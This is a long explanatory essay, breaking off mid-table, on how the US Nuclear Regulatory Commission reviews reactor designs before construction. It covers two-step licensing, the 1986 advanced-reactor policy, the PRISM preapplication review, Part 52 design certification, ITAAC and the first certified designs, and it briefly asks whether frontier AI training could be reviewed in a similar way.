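# How the NRC Reviews Reactor Designs Before Construction, and Whether Frontier AI Training Could Be Reviewed in the Same Way

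## Reactor licensing before 1989, and the ideas needed to follow it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses the construction and operation of civilian nuclear reactors. Designers can also ask the NRC what could keep a design from being licensed, years before any utility has picked a site. The NRC made this early contact its official policy in 1986 and has since added formal procedures for it.

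The practice bears on when a safety regulator should first review a dangerous technology. A regulator who waits for the finished product has the best evidence but the least influence, because the developer has already spent the money and made the main choices. An earlier review can still change those choices, but the regulator has to judge something incomplete. Governments now face this question with frontier AI models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time. The NRC's approach to reactors is one possible template for reviewing these models during training.

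A developer makes a frontier model in stages. During planning, it chooses the model's size and structure, gathers data, and reserves computing power. It often also trains small models to forecast how the large one will perform. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips, the model learns to predict text and other data in a very large collection. The developer saves copies along the way. Post-training turns that predictor into a usable assistant or agent through further training on examples, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming. The developer tests for capabilities and dangerous behavior during and after training. Internal use by the developer's staff often starts before release and can continue even if the model is never released. Release gives outsiders access, and the developer may keep revising the model afterwards.

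### The legal test and the evidence for it

Before the NRC licenses a reactor, it must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, aaphrase quoted by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a think tank that favors advanced reactors. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) says the agency also has duties toward the common defense and security and toward the environment. Neither "reasonable" nor "adequate" is defined numerically, and together they fall well short of a guarantee. In practice the standard is a minimum. The NRC can order changes to a licensed plant when adequate protection requires them, but for improvements beyond that, it must show that the benefits justify the costs.

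The applicant, not the NRC, has to make the case in a safety analysis report that the reactor would be safe. The report describes the reactor's design and design criteria, detailed data on the site, a set of hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent those accidents or lessen their effects. NRC staff compare the report with the regulations and write up their findings in a safety evaluation.

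The hypothetical accidents include the plant's design-basis events, which are the failures and disturbances that the designer must assume will happen and must show the plant can survive within set limits. A standard example is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a large pipe breaks, cooling water escapes, and emergency systems have to inject new water fast enough to keep the core from melting. Engineers call this analysis deterministic because it takes the event as given, regardless of its likelihood. They usually also assume that a single safety component fails at the worst moment.

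Real accidents can involve many separate failures. Commissioner James Asselstine, writing in the Federal Register (1986), pointed to an accident at the Davis-Besse plant in June 1985 that involved 14. In August 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985), a separate policy for accidents worse than the design basis.

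The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a calculation of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts trace chains of failures and estimate the frequency of each chain and the harm that would follow. As a made-up example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and all its backup generators then fail to start one time in a thousand. The combination should occur about once in 10,000 years. Doing this for thousands of chains shows which ones contribute most to the risk, so designers can focus on those. The accuracy of the result depends on failure data, which are scarce for a new kind of machine, and a single cause such as a flood can disable several backups that were assumed to be independent.

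The National Academies recount that early regulators wrote the NRC's basic rules as prescriptive requirements, based on deterministic analysis and engineering judgment. Regulators later added probabilistic methods on top of these rules.

### The two-step route

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of both promoting and regulating it. The NRC took over regulation in 1975. Under the Act, a utility needed separate permissions to build a plant and to run it. The AEC issued its first provisional construction permits in May 1956, for Dresden Unit 1 and Indian Point Unit 1, according to GAIN (2021), a Department of Energy initiative for nuclear developers. In 1957 Congress added a mandatory review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert body, and an opportunity for a public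 hearing.

The NRC calls this route Part 50 in its rulebook. In its mature form, it had the steps below. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes them in more detail.

1. The utility applies for a construction permit. It files a preliminary safety analysis report, an assessment of the plant's environmental impact, and information for an antitrust review.
2. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the site, the design, the plant's expected response to accidents, the utility's technical qualifications and the emergency plans, and publish a safety evaluation.
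3. The ACRS holds its own meetings with the applicant and the staff, and reports to the five commissioners.
4. A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, holds a public hearing. The law makes this hearing compulsory, and members of the public can petition to join it as full parties.
5. With the construction permit in hand, the utility builds the plant and finishes the design as it goes.
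6. The utility applies for an operating license, this time with a final safety analysis report on the completed design and its operating and emergency procedures. Staff and ACRS review the plant again. A second hearing takes place only if someone with an affected interest asks for one and obtains it.
7. The NRC issues the operating license, and the utility may load fuel.

The first permission rested on much less information than the second. For a construction permit, the agency examined the site closely but, in the National Academies' account, needed only a general description of the reactor. This helped utilities, which could break ground before assembling all the technical material and correct problems that came up during construction before submitting the final design. The National Academies still see Part 50 as a sensible route for the first plant of a new type.

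The drawback was that the agency could approve a plant while serious questions about it stayed open. An early example was Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled breeder reactor near Detroit about which the ACRS had safety concerns. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reports that the AEC withheld the committee's report from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while his agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit, which put off the hard questions until after the reactor was built. Fermi 1 got its operating license, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant.

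Two-step licensing also did little to make plants alike. Each permit covered a particular plant at a particular site, so each utility could order its own variant from its own engineers, and the staff had to review each one largely from scratch. The commissioners knew this was a problem. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper lists statements in favor of standard designs from July 1977 and August 1978, and describes applicants' use of the option as considerable. But few new plants were left to standardize, because utilities had stopped ordering them and were cancelling or deferring many already on order. The commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Standardization* (1987) again encouraged standard designs, this time with an emphasis on certifying designs that were essentially complete.

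Late changes were the costliest consequence of two-step licensing. If reviewers at the operating-license stage objected to something in the final design, the utility might have to rip out and rebuild parts of a nearly finished reactor. Opponents of the plant could also intervene again at this stage. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*, stresses that both steps were legal processes in which they could take part. By then the owner had borrowed and spent most of the money, and every month of delay added interest.

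On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The accident began with a small leak rather than the large pipe break that had dominated safety analysis. In a timeline of its history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the accident led to a major review of its practices and much stricter oversight. The agency drew up a long action plan for existing plants and wrote new requirements for pending construction permits. Utilities with half-built reactors had to fit these requirements into designs they had settled years before.

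New emergency-planning rules also gave local governments new leverage over nuclear plants. On Long Island, the state and county governments refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant. The NRC licensed Shoreham for full power in April 1989, but its owner had already agreed with New York State to close it. The plant, which cost its owner more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service.

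It is harder to say how much of the industry's collapse the licensing process caused. In about 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 126 operating licenses that the two agencies had issued over five decades, and about 100 more plants that had entered the process without completing it. Many of those plants would have failed under any procedure. *Development and Utilization of the NRC Policy Statement*, a 1988 staff report by Williams and King, says that the Summit and Fulton gas-cooled reactors had favorable safety evaluations and ACRS letters by 1975, and that their owners cancelled them for economic reasons. So the two-step route seems to have increased financial risk without being its only source.

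### The 1986 policy on advanced reactors

Nearly all of the commercial plants were light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Designers who wanted to use helium or liquid sodium also had to deal with detailed NRC rules written for water. Williams and King describe the reviews of the 1950s and early 1960s as highly customized and dependent on the judgment of the people involved. Later the staff aimed at a "comparable level of safety". They applied a light-water rule directly where it fitted, adapted it where only its purpose was relevant, and wrote a new criterion where neither approach worked, as with the handling of sodium. A designer could not know beforehand which rules the staff would apply, adapt, or replace.

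Reviewing concepts earlier did not solve this by itself. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked at a range of alternative reactors for a federal study on nuclear proliferation and concluded that it lacked the information to judge conclusively how safe they were relative to one another or whether it could license them.

The commissioners discussed the matter in November 1983, published a proposal in March 1985 and received 20 responses. Almost all commenters liked the aims, but most asked the agency not to make them requirements. The final statement appeared in the Federal Register on July 8, 1986. The commissioners wanted designers, vendors and other government agencies to contact the NRC as early as possible. They also promised to publish their views on what an advanced reactor should be like, and to comment promptly on what a given design meant for safety and regulation. An Advanced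 Reactors Group within the staff would be the point of contact.

The statement listed nine desirable attributes, including simpler and more reliable systems for shutting down the reactor and removing leftover heat, preferably by natural forces such as gravity and convection; slower accident progression, so that operators have time to think; and several barriers against a release of radiation. The commissioners expected at least the same degree of protection as existing light water reactors gave. They also expected larger safety margins, but Williams and King state explicitly that the commissioners did not require them.

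Asselstine dissented on this point. He argued that the agency had spent thirty years reacting to whatever designers proposed, and that competition had pushed designers to cut costs in containment buildings and run cores close to the limits of their materials. He wanted the NRC to state what it would require of the next generation of reactors on containment, core power density, multiple failures and prototypes. Many foreign regulators required four independent sets of safety systems where the NRC required two. He wrote that the country should not pass on designs so risky that a fleet of 100 reactors would have a 50% chance of a meltdown in any ten- to twenty-year period. Assuming a constant rate, that works out at one meltdown per 1,400 to 2,900 years of reactor operation.

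Commissioner Frederick Bernthal replied that Asselstine's claims about containment and core power had no scientific support. He wrote that detailed specifications would exceed the NRC's mandate and capability, and that some advanced designs might be safe with less containment than existing plants had. He compared the new policy to the Federal Aviation Administration's long-standing practice of reviewing and commenting on new airframe designs early.

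The disagreement was over how much a regulator should specify before it has seen a design. The majority held that guidance had to stay general until someone submitted a concept, since anything firmer might shut out good ideas. A legal limit also supported general guidance, because Congress had barred the NRC from designing reactors itself so that it would never have to generate basic design data and then defend them. Still, Asselstine reasonably worried that an agency that only encourages safer designs can do little when a developer decides they cost too much.

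The commissioners kept to the majority's approach. A 1994 revision dealt only with the use of metric units. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008), written with the attacks of September 11, 2001 in mind, raised the number of attributes from nine to fourteen. The new ones covered security, aircraft impact and theft of nuclear material. The commissioners also asked designers to think early about emergency planning and international safeguards inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC's safety record, asked the agency to write the expectations into its binding design criteria. The NRC declined, saying it did not mean to raise the minimum.

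### PRISM and the MHTGR: judging an unfinished design

Williams and King set out a voluntary early review that would come before any formal application. The designer would supply a description of the whole plant, its proposed safety criteria, an analysis of major accidents, a PRA, and an account of the research still to be done. The staff would identify the main safety issues, indicate which licensing criteria applied, judge whether the research program was adequate, and say whether they saw any obvious obstacle to a license. Because staff time was limited, they would first review designs with better prospects for safety, stronger industrial backing, or a mandate from Congress or the executive branch.

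PRISM (Power Reactor Innovative Small Module), which General Electric designed for the Department of Energy, went through this process at length. A factory would build sodium-cooled modules, each producing 471 megawatts of heat, and ship them by rail to sites where they would sit in underground silos. Nine modules would form a power station producing 1,395 megawatts of electricity. If the core overheated, the physical properties of its metal fuel and structure were supposed to reduce its power without operator action, and passive systems would remove the remaining heat.

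The Department submitted its preliminary safety document in November 1986. In a draft evaluation in September 1989, the staff identified vulnerabilities in the passive shutdown. The Department and General Electric responded in 1990 with amendments that included design changes. In April 1993 the staff sent the commissioners a list of eight issues on which PRISM departed significantly from light-water practice, among them containment performance, emergency planning, the number and role of operators, and the core's tendency to gain power if its coolant boiled away. The commissioners approved the staff's recommendations on all eight that July, and the staff published the final evaluation in 1994.

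That document, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module (PRISM)*, shows fairly precisely what reviewers can learn from a concept. The staff could compare the design with existing rules and say where new ones were needed. They could run their own computer analyses of extreme events, such as the failure of all the coolant pumps, and compare the results with the designer's. They could also identify missing tests, some of which would require a prototype. On this basis, they and the ACRS found "no obvious impediments" to licensing PRISM.

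The staff could not approve the design because it was still changing and the research on it was incomplete. Much of their assessment rested on the designer's expectations of how the fuel and safety systems would behave, which that research was meant to confirm. The commissioners also kept the final say on every matter in the report. "No obvious impediments" is therefore a weak finding, and a developer could not have taken it to a bank as a promise of a license. The exchange between 1989 and 1990 was more valuable, because the staff found a weakness while the designers could still fix it by changing drawings. But the review took more than seven years from first submission to final report. Congress ended the liquid-metal reactor program in 1994, and no application to certify PRISM followed.

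The modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (MHTGR), another Department of Energy project, raised similar difficulties with a different technology. Its designers relied on ceramic coatings around each tiny fuel particle to hold in radioactive material, so they proposed to leave out the usual leak-tight containment building. The staff issued a draft evaluation in 1989. They could assess the designers' reasoning, but nobody had yet completed the fuel tests needed to show whether the coatings would perform as claimed. In their 1993 paper, the staff combined the policy questions from the MHTGR, PRISM and two foreign designs, PIUS and CANDU 3, so that the commissioners could settle common issues such as containment once for several reactors.

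In reviewing PRISM, the staff repeatedly deferred open points to "design certification", when they expected the designer to supply the missing data and analyses. The NRC had created that stage only in 1989, in a set of rules called Part 52, so that it could give a complete design binding approval before anyone built it.

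## How design certification works, and the first certified designs, 1989 to 2006

The NRC published Part 52 on April 18, 1989, and it took effect a month later. The older two-step route stayed available, but Part 52 added three ways to settle licensing questions earlier. With an early site permit, the NRC approves a site before a company has chosen a reactor for it. With a design certification, it approves a reactor design without reference to a particular site. A combined license authorizes a company to build a plant and, once the plant has passed a set of checks written into the license, to run it. An applicant for a combined license can cite a site permit and a certified design, and the NRC will not reopen what it decided in them.

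The commissioners hoped to resolve almost every safety question about a reactor design once, before construction began. If they succeeded, a utility would hear objections while they could still be fixed by changing the drawings, and later plants of the same design would need far less review. But a designer would have to complete most of the engineering without a customer, and the savings would come only if several utilities then bought the same design and did not change it.

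### Arguments over the 1989 rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained its reasoning in a long preamble to the rule. For years it had asked Congress for a law on standard designs. While answering members' questions about whether it needed one, it came to believe that it could do much of what it wanted under existing law. Its goal was safety more than early decisions, because combined licenses alone could have produced those. It also avoided setting new safety standards in the rule, which deals mostly with procedure.

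The agency received more than 70 sets of comments on its draft. Nearly all the commenters liked the idea of standard designs and early decisions, but they disagreed about how complete a design had to be. A reactor vendor usually designed the "nuclear island", meaning the reactor and its safety systems, while an engineering firm designed the turbines and most other equipment, known as the balance of plant. An industry group, the Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), wanted the NRC to certify major portions of a plant separately. Westinghouse, the Department of Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted it to certify only whole plants. The commissioners largely agreed with these three, because long experience had shown that trouble in the balance of plant can endanger the nuclear island. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, had begun with a pump failure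 on the turbine side.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also wanted to reserve certification for advanced designs. It argued that a company with a choice would submit a familiar design, because the NRC might demand a full-scale prototype of an unfamiliar one. The commissioners replied that existing light water reactors already gave a high degree of protection, and that companies could share the cost of a prototype and then sell its electricity. But companies still had an incentive to submit a familiar design, since it needed no prototype.

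The legal form of certification was also disputed. The NRC could have issued each certification as a license belonging to the designer, but it chose to issue a regulation. A regulation applies to everyone, lets the agency avoid trial-like hearings where they are of no use, and allows foreign companies to submit designs. As a result, a designer does not own its certification and cannot sell or transfer it, though patents and trade-secret law protect the design itself. The NRC will also normally consider a combined license for a certified design only if the original sponsor supplies the design or another supplier shows that it is qualified to do so.

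The deepest disagreement was over public hearings. Some in the industry wanted no hearing after construction, while some critics wanted one on any issue. The commissioners allowed a hearing just before operation but limited it to whether the builder had met the conditions in the license. They said the public could still contest everything else earlier. That is formally true, but it is hard on local residents, who would have to comment on a generic design years before they knew anyone wanted to build it near them. Opponents challenged the combined license in court and lost in 1992. Congress wrote the procedure into the Atomic Energy Act later that year.

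### What the designer has to submit

The current requirements are in eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, the government's online text of Part 52. Section 52.47 requires an application to contain enough information for the commissioners to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions about the design. The information should be detailed enough for a future plant owner to write purchasing and construction specifications, and for the NRC to write inspection requirements. The design must be "essentially complete" apart from site-specific items such as the structure that draws in cooling water.

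The main contents are:

- **An assumed site.** The designer picks limits for such things as earthquakes and weather. A company that later wants to build the plant has to show that its real site fits within them.
- **A final safety analysis report.** It covers the final design of every major system, from the core to the containment.
- **A comparison with the NRC's Standard Review Plan.** This is the manual that staff use to review water-cooled reactors. The designer must explain each departure from it.
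- **Answers to known problems.** These include the requirements that followed Three Mile Island, relevant safety issues that the NRC still lists as unresolved, and lessons from operating plants.
- **A PRA.** For light water reactors, the designer must also describe features that would prevent or limit severe accidents, such as a hydrogen explosion or molten fuel attacking the concrete beneath it.
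- **Requirements for anything outside the certified design.** The designer supplies a concept for the missing parts and states what they must do for the rest of the plant to work safely.
- **Proposed inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC).** The builder will use these to show that the finished plant matches the design.

In one of the required deterministic analyses, the designer assumes that the core has released radioactive material into the containment and calculates how much would leak out. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, so the limit equals roughly forty years of normal exposure. The calculation has a clear pass mark, and NRC staff can repeat it with their own computer programs before construction.

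A designer compares its design with the edition of the manual in force six months before the NRC formally accepts the application. If the staff later revise the manual, the designer does not have to redo the comparison.

### Proof for new safety features

Because a finished drawing does not prove that a new safety system works, section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations requires further proof. The section covers designs that differ significantly from earlier light water reactors or that rely on passive or other innovative safety features. The designer can provide this proof in two ways.

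The applicant can show by analysis, tests, experience or a combination that each safety feature performs as intended and that the features do not interfere with one another. For this option, it also needs enough data to check the computer programs used in the safety analysis across normal operation, disturbances and accidents. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over a similar range of conditions. The NRC may require extra safety features at a prototype, or limit where and how it runs, in case the tests go wrong.

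In 1989 the commissioners described what testing they expected different kinds of reactor to need. Improved versions of existing plants would need no special test program. Light water reactors with passive safety systems would need tests, but probably not a prototype. Reactors with other coolants would probably need a prototype, because nobody had licensed and operated their passive systems in the United States. The commissioners thought it very unlikely that they would certify any advanced design on analysis alone.

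They named eight designs as examples of these categories, including PRISM and the MHTGR. Only three were certified, all light water reactors. The test requirement was one obstacle for the others, but weak demand and the loss of federal money also stopped several.

### From application to regulation

A designer can apply for certification without a site or a customer. Many designers talk to the NRC staff first, but the formal process starts with the application.

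**Acceptance review.** If the application is complete enough to review, the staff "docket" it, meaning they open a formal case. According to the NRC, General Electric applied for certification of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) on September 29, 1987, and the agency docketed the application on February 22, 1988. In December 2013, however, the staff declined to docket the first application for South Korea's APR1400 because it lacked information in several areas. The companies behind it applied again a year later.

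**Technical review.** Specialists in fuel, structures, electrical systems and other fields review the safety analysis. They send the designer written requests for additional information, and they may audit its calculations or run their own. They might ask why a pump still works at a certain temperature, or which test supports a number in a computer model. An answer can settle the point, lead to another request, or cause the designer to change the design. Reviewers often publish a draft safety evaluation that lists the open points, then work through them before writing the final one.

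**ACRS review.** As under Part 50, the ACRS reports to the commissioners. It usually discusses difficult subjects with the designer and staff during the review, so its members can raise objections before the staff have settled their views.

**Public comment.** The NRC publishes a proposed regulation in the Federal Register and invites comments. The commissioners can also hold a legislative hearing, where participants present views and evidence without the formalities of a trial.

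**Decision.** The commissioners must find, among other things, that there is reasonable assurance that the design complies with the law and the NRC's regulations, that the applicant is technically qualified, and that the proposed ITAAC are necessary and sufficient. If they approve the design, the certification becomes an appendix to Part 52.

A certification lasted 15 years until July 2025, when the NRC raised the term to 40 years. Anyone can apply for a renewal, which lasts from 10 to 40 years. The NRC generally judges a renewal against the regulations that applied when it first certified the design, and it can add requirements only on limited grounds.

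Because a certification is a regulation, even a small revision requires a new rule. In October 2026 the NRC announced that it had updated the AP1000, a later Westinghouse design, and extended its certification through 2066, as *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) reported. On December 4 it withdrew the renewal because someone had submitted an adverse comment on a companion proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026). The NRC publishes a rule and a companion proposal together when it expects no opposition. If it receives a significant objection, it must return to the ordinary procedure and answer the comment before it can finish the rule.

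### Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 2*

In 1989 the NRC's commissioners put off deciding how much of a plant's design to write into the regulation. Because a regulation is hard to change, including every part might have forced a builder to get federal permission to use a different valve, while including very little could have let each owner depart from the standard design. The commissioners and the industry settled on a system of tiers while the staff were reviewing the first applications.

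The designer puts its approved design information into a design control document, which the certification regulation makes binding. The document has two tiers, and some Tier 2 items have special protection.

| Category | What it contains | How the owner of one plant can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The main features and functions of the design, the ITAAC, the limits on the site, and the most important requirements for parts outside the certified design | The owner must ask the NRC for an exemption. An owner that already has a license also needs an amendment to it. |
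| Tier 2 | The much larger body of supporting detail, including most of the safety analysis | The owner can make the change itself if a written evaluation shows that it stays within set limits. |
| Tier 2* | Selected Tier 2 items that the NRC considers too important for the owner to change alone, such as fuel design limits and some design methods | The owner needs NRC approval. For some items this protection ends when the plant first reaches full power. |

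Suppose a certified plant has three emergency diesel generators in separate rooms. The number of generators and their separation might be in Tier 1, and the design of each generator's lubrication system in Tier 2. An owner who wants a different oil pump would evaluate in writing whether the new pump affects anything in Tier 1, Tier 2* or the plant's operating limits, and whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure. If it did none of these, the owner could install the pump and keep a record for NRC inspectors. Moving two generators into one room would need an exemption, and the NRC would have to consider whether the reason for the move outweighed the loss of standardization.

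These rules cover changes at one plant. To alter either tier for every future plant, the NRC has to amend the regulation.

Correcting a minor dimension or a wrongly described pipe in Tier 1 can require a formal exemption, even when the correction has no bearing on safety. Designers therefore have good reason to keep Tier 1 short and general. Reviewers have reason to want more in Tier 1 or Tier 2*, because an owner cannot change those commitments without NRC approval.

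### ITAAC: checking the plant against the design

Each ITAAC has three parts: a commitment taken from the design; an inspection, test or analysis; and a criterion for passing. Here is a simplified example for the emergency diesel generators.

| Design commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Each generator can supply power soon after the plant loses its normal electricity supply. | The builder sends a start signal to each installed generator and measures its voltage and frequency. | Each generator reaches the required voltage and frequency within 20 seconds. |

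The commitment comes from the accident analysis. If that analysis assumes that emergency pumps have power after 20 seconds, a slower generator could make its results wrong. The NRC settles the 20-second figure during certification, so the only question left for the construction stage is whether the plant's generators meet it.

Suppose one generator takes 23 seconds. The company holding the combined license can repair it and repeat the test. It can instead ask the NRC for an exemption from the certified ITAAC and an amendment to its license, but then it has to show that the plant is safe with the slower generator. In the meantime, it can continue building at its own risk.

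Once the generator passes, the company sends the NRC a closure notice with enough information to show that it ran the test and met the criterion. The agency must ensure that the company performs the required tests, and it publishes the company's notices and the staff's conclusions. If a mechanic later replaces the part that controls the engine's speed, the old result may no longer hold, so the company must tell the NRC and show that the generator still meets the criterion.

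At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the agency publishes a notice of intended operation. People whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must offer initial evidence that the plant has not met, or will not meet, an acceptance criterion, and that the failure would undermine adequate protection of the public. An objector could argue that the test equipment gave a false reading, but not that 20 seconds is too slow, because the NRC decided that question in the certification.

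The company cannot operate the plant until the commissioners find that the plant meets the criteria, but they can allow temporary operation during a hearing if they judge it safe. After the final finding, most ITAAC expire and the ordinary rules for operating plants apply instead.

ITAAC work well only if both sides can tell whether the plant has passed. A criterion such as "within 20 seconds" leaves little to argue about, whereas "acceptable performance" would leave a safety decision until the end of construction, which the commissioners wanted to avoid. Even with good criteria, ITAAC catch only the kinds of defects that someone thought to test for, so the NRC still relies on quality assurance and ordinary inspections to find the others.

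### Certifying a design with parts unfinished

The requirement for a complete design caused problems in the first reviews. In the early 1990s, General Electric could not sensibly finish designing the ABWR's digital control system, because electronics were changing quickly and a builder might not order the equipment for another ten years. A design finished then would have been obsolete by the time of the order, and the certification would have made it difficult to replace.

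The staff's solution was design acceptance criteria, a special kind of ITAAC that applies to the remaining design work as well as to the finished equipment. The designer specifies the methods, limits and steps that engineers will follow to finish that part of the design, and the NRC makes its safety decision on that basis. For the ABWR, the staff accepted this approach in four areas: digital instrumentation and controls, the control room, piping, and protection of workers from radiation.

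Detailed pipe analysis depends on the exact equipment and routing, so the designer committed to approved calculation methods and stress limits. Radiation levels in each room depend partly on the equipment the builder buys, so the designer committed to methods for calculating shielding and to exposure limits. For the control room, the designer laid out a process in which engineers would analyze what operators had to do, design the displays and controls to suit those tasks, and then test the result with trained operators in a simulator.

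The designer or the utility eventually has to give the NRC the missing detail. The designer can add it to the certification, since section 52.63 specifically allows the agency to amend a certification for this purpose. A utility can submit it with its application for a combined license, or complete the work afterwards and demonstrate compliance through the ITAAC. Waiting lets the builder use more modern equipment, but it brings back some of the two-step route's risk of expensive late changes.

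Design acceptance criteria show that a regulator can make a binding decision about unfinished work. The NRC accepted them only where engineers already had trusted methods and could state in advance what a satisfactory result would be. The piping criteria easily met that condition. The criteria for software and control rooms were weaker, because a good process does not guarantee a good product, and judging whether a team has followed the process takes some discretion. The NRC did not use design acceptance criteria to get around missing evidence about basic safety, such as whether PRISM's passive shutdown would work. A regulator reviewing a frontier AI model before training would face both unfinished work and missing evidence about basic safety. It could approve a plan for testing the model, but it still would not know which dangerous capabilities the model would have.

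### Finality

Under Section 52.63, while a certification is in force, the NRC must treat the matters it resolved in that certification as settled in later licensing decisions and in the hearing before operation. The agency can amend the certification only through a new rulemaking with public comment.

In 1989 the commissioners allowed amendments only to bring the design into compliance with regulations that applied when it was certified, or to ensure adequate protection. They applied the same test to proposals from the designer, the public and the agency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a cost-benefit test even for changes needed to comply with existing rules, but the commissioners refused.

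By 2026 the list had grown to seven grounds. In addition to the original two, the NRC can now amend a certification to:

- reduce unnecessary regulatory burden while maintaining protection;
- add details that design acceptance criteria had left for later;
- correct material errors;
- make a substantial improvement in safety, reliability or security that justifies its cost;
- increase standardization.

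An amendment normally applies to every plant that uses the design. The NRC can order a change to an approved part of a single plant only for compliance or adequate protection. It must also find special circumstances and weigh the harm to standardization.

As with licensed plants, the NRC has to justify the cost of safety improvements that go beyond adequate protection. Developers benefit from knowing this in advance. But a certification also preserves the reviewers' judgment for its 40-year term, and the reviewers may have retired long before anyone builds the plant.

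In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove increased standardization from the list and to make it easier for plant owners to change their designs (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal would give owners more freedom during construction. It would also move the agency away from its 1989 warning that frequent changes to certified designs, or to the plants using them, would defeat the safety purpose of standardization.

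### Standard design approval

A designer that does not want to go through rulemaking can ask for a standard design approval, which the NRC staff decide on themselves. They can approve a whole reactor or a major portion of one, so a company could submit its reactor systems and leave the rest of the plant to a later applicant.

The technical review is much the same. The designer submits a final safety analysis report and a PRA and meets the same requirements for testing new safety features, and the ACRS reviews the design. But the designer does not have to supply ITAAC or an environmental report with the application, and there is no public comment period on a proposed regulation.

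The approval is correspondingly weaker. The staff and the ACRS must rely on it in later applications unless significant new information or other good cause justifies another look, but the commissioners and licensing boards are free to disagree with it. According to an NRC brochure, opponents can therefore raise the same issues again at a licensing hearing. An approval lasts 15 years, and the NRC cannot renew it.

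Under the early version of Part 52, a designer had to obtain a final design approval from the staff before its design could be certified. In 1989, NUMARC asked the commissioners to protect existing approvals from new demands during the certification review. The commissioners declined, saying that this would turn a staff opinion into a partial certification. A design approval can still suit a company that expects to revise its design soon, or one that already has a customer and needs the staff's conclusions more than the protection of certification.

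### The first three designs

The ABWR and System 80+ were improved versions of familiar reactors. Combustion Engineering designed System 80+, a large pressurized water reactor, and applied for certification on March 30, 1989 (NRC 1995). Both applications predated Part 52, so the staff had to develop the tiers, the ITAAC and the design acceptance criteria while reviewing the designs.

The staff gave both designs final design approval in July 1994, nearly seven years after General Electric's application and more than five years after Combustion Engineering's. Turning these approvals into regulations took almost three more years. The NRC published the proposed System 80+ rule in April 1995. The agency's 2007 rewrite of Part 52, *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, dates the two certifications to May 12 and May 21, 1997.

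Some of that delay came from inventing the process. But rulemaking was slow even after the staff had finished their technical work, which helps explain why some later designers preferred a standard design approval.

The first ABWR, Unit 6 at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, began commercial operation in November 1996, six months before the NRC certified the American version. Other ABWRs followed in Japan. In 2016 the NRC issued combined licenses for two at the South Texas Project, but the owners never started construction and gave up the licenses in 2018. Nobody has built a System 80+, although South Korean engineers used it as a starting point for the APR1400.

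The AP600 was a harder test of the 1989 rule. Westinghouse applied in June 1992 for a 600-megawatt reactor that would rely on gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas to cool the core in an accident. These forces are weaker than those of electric pumps, so a small error in predicting pressure or flow could matter a lot. Westinghouse had to support its calculations with experiments to meet the NRC's testing requirement.

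Westinghouse tested the AP600 design with scale models heated by electricity instead of nuclear fuel. A facility in Italy reproduced the reactor's full height and pressure with a much smaller volume of water. Another at Oregon State University used a quarter-height model at low pressure to study the later stages of an accident. The NRC paid for separate experiments at a large Japanese facility. Engineers opened valves or simulated broken pipes, measured how water and steam moved, and compared the results with computer predictions. The NRC certified the AP600 on December 23, 1999, seven and a half years after the application, without asking for a prototype.

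The experiments gave reviewers evidence about an unbuilt reactor but depended on good knowledge of how water behaves at different scales. Engineers could calculate which features of a small model would carry over to a full-size plant and which would be distorted. They also knew most of the accidents they needed to reproduce.

No utility ordered an AP600. Natural gas plants were cheaper in the late 1990s, and a 600-megawatt reactor had to spread its high fixed costs over relatively little electricity. Westinghouse enlarged the design into the AP1000, reused much of the AP600's testing and analysis, and applied for a new certification in 2002. The NRC granted it in January 2006, less than four years later.

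None of the first three certified designs has been built in the United States. Their reviews showed that the NRC could complete a certification and, in the AP600's case, that reviewing one design could speed up the review of the next. It was still unknown whether early approval would prevent expensive surprises during construction.

The NRC's online index to Part 52, *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, lists seven certified designs. The table gives each design's electrical output and uses the date the NRC published the final rule as the certification date.

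| Design | Applicant | Type and approximate size | Applied | Certified | Built in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | General Electric | Boiling water, 1,350 MW | September 1987 | May 1997 | No; built in Japan |
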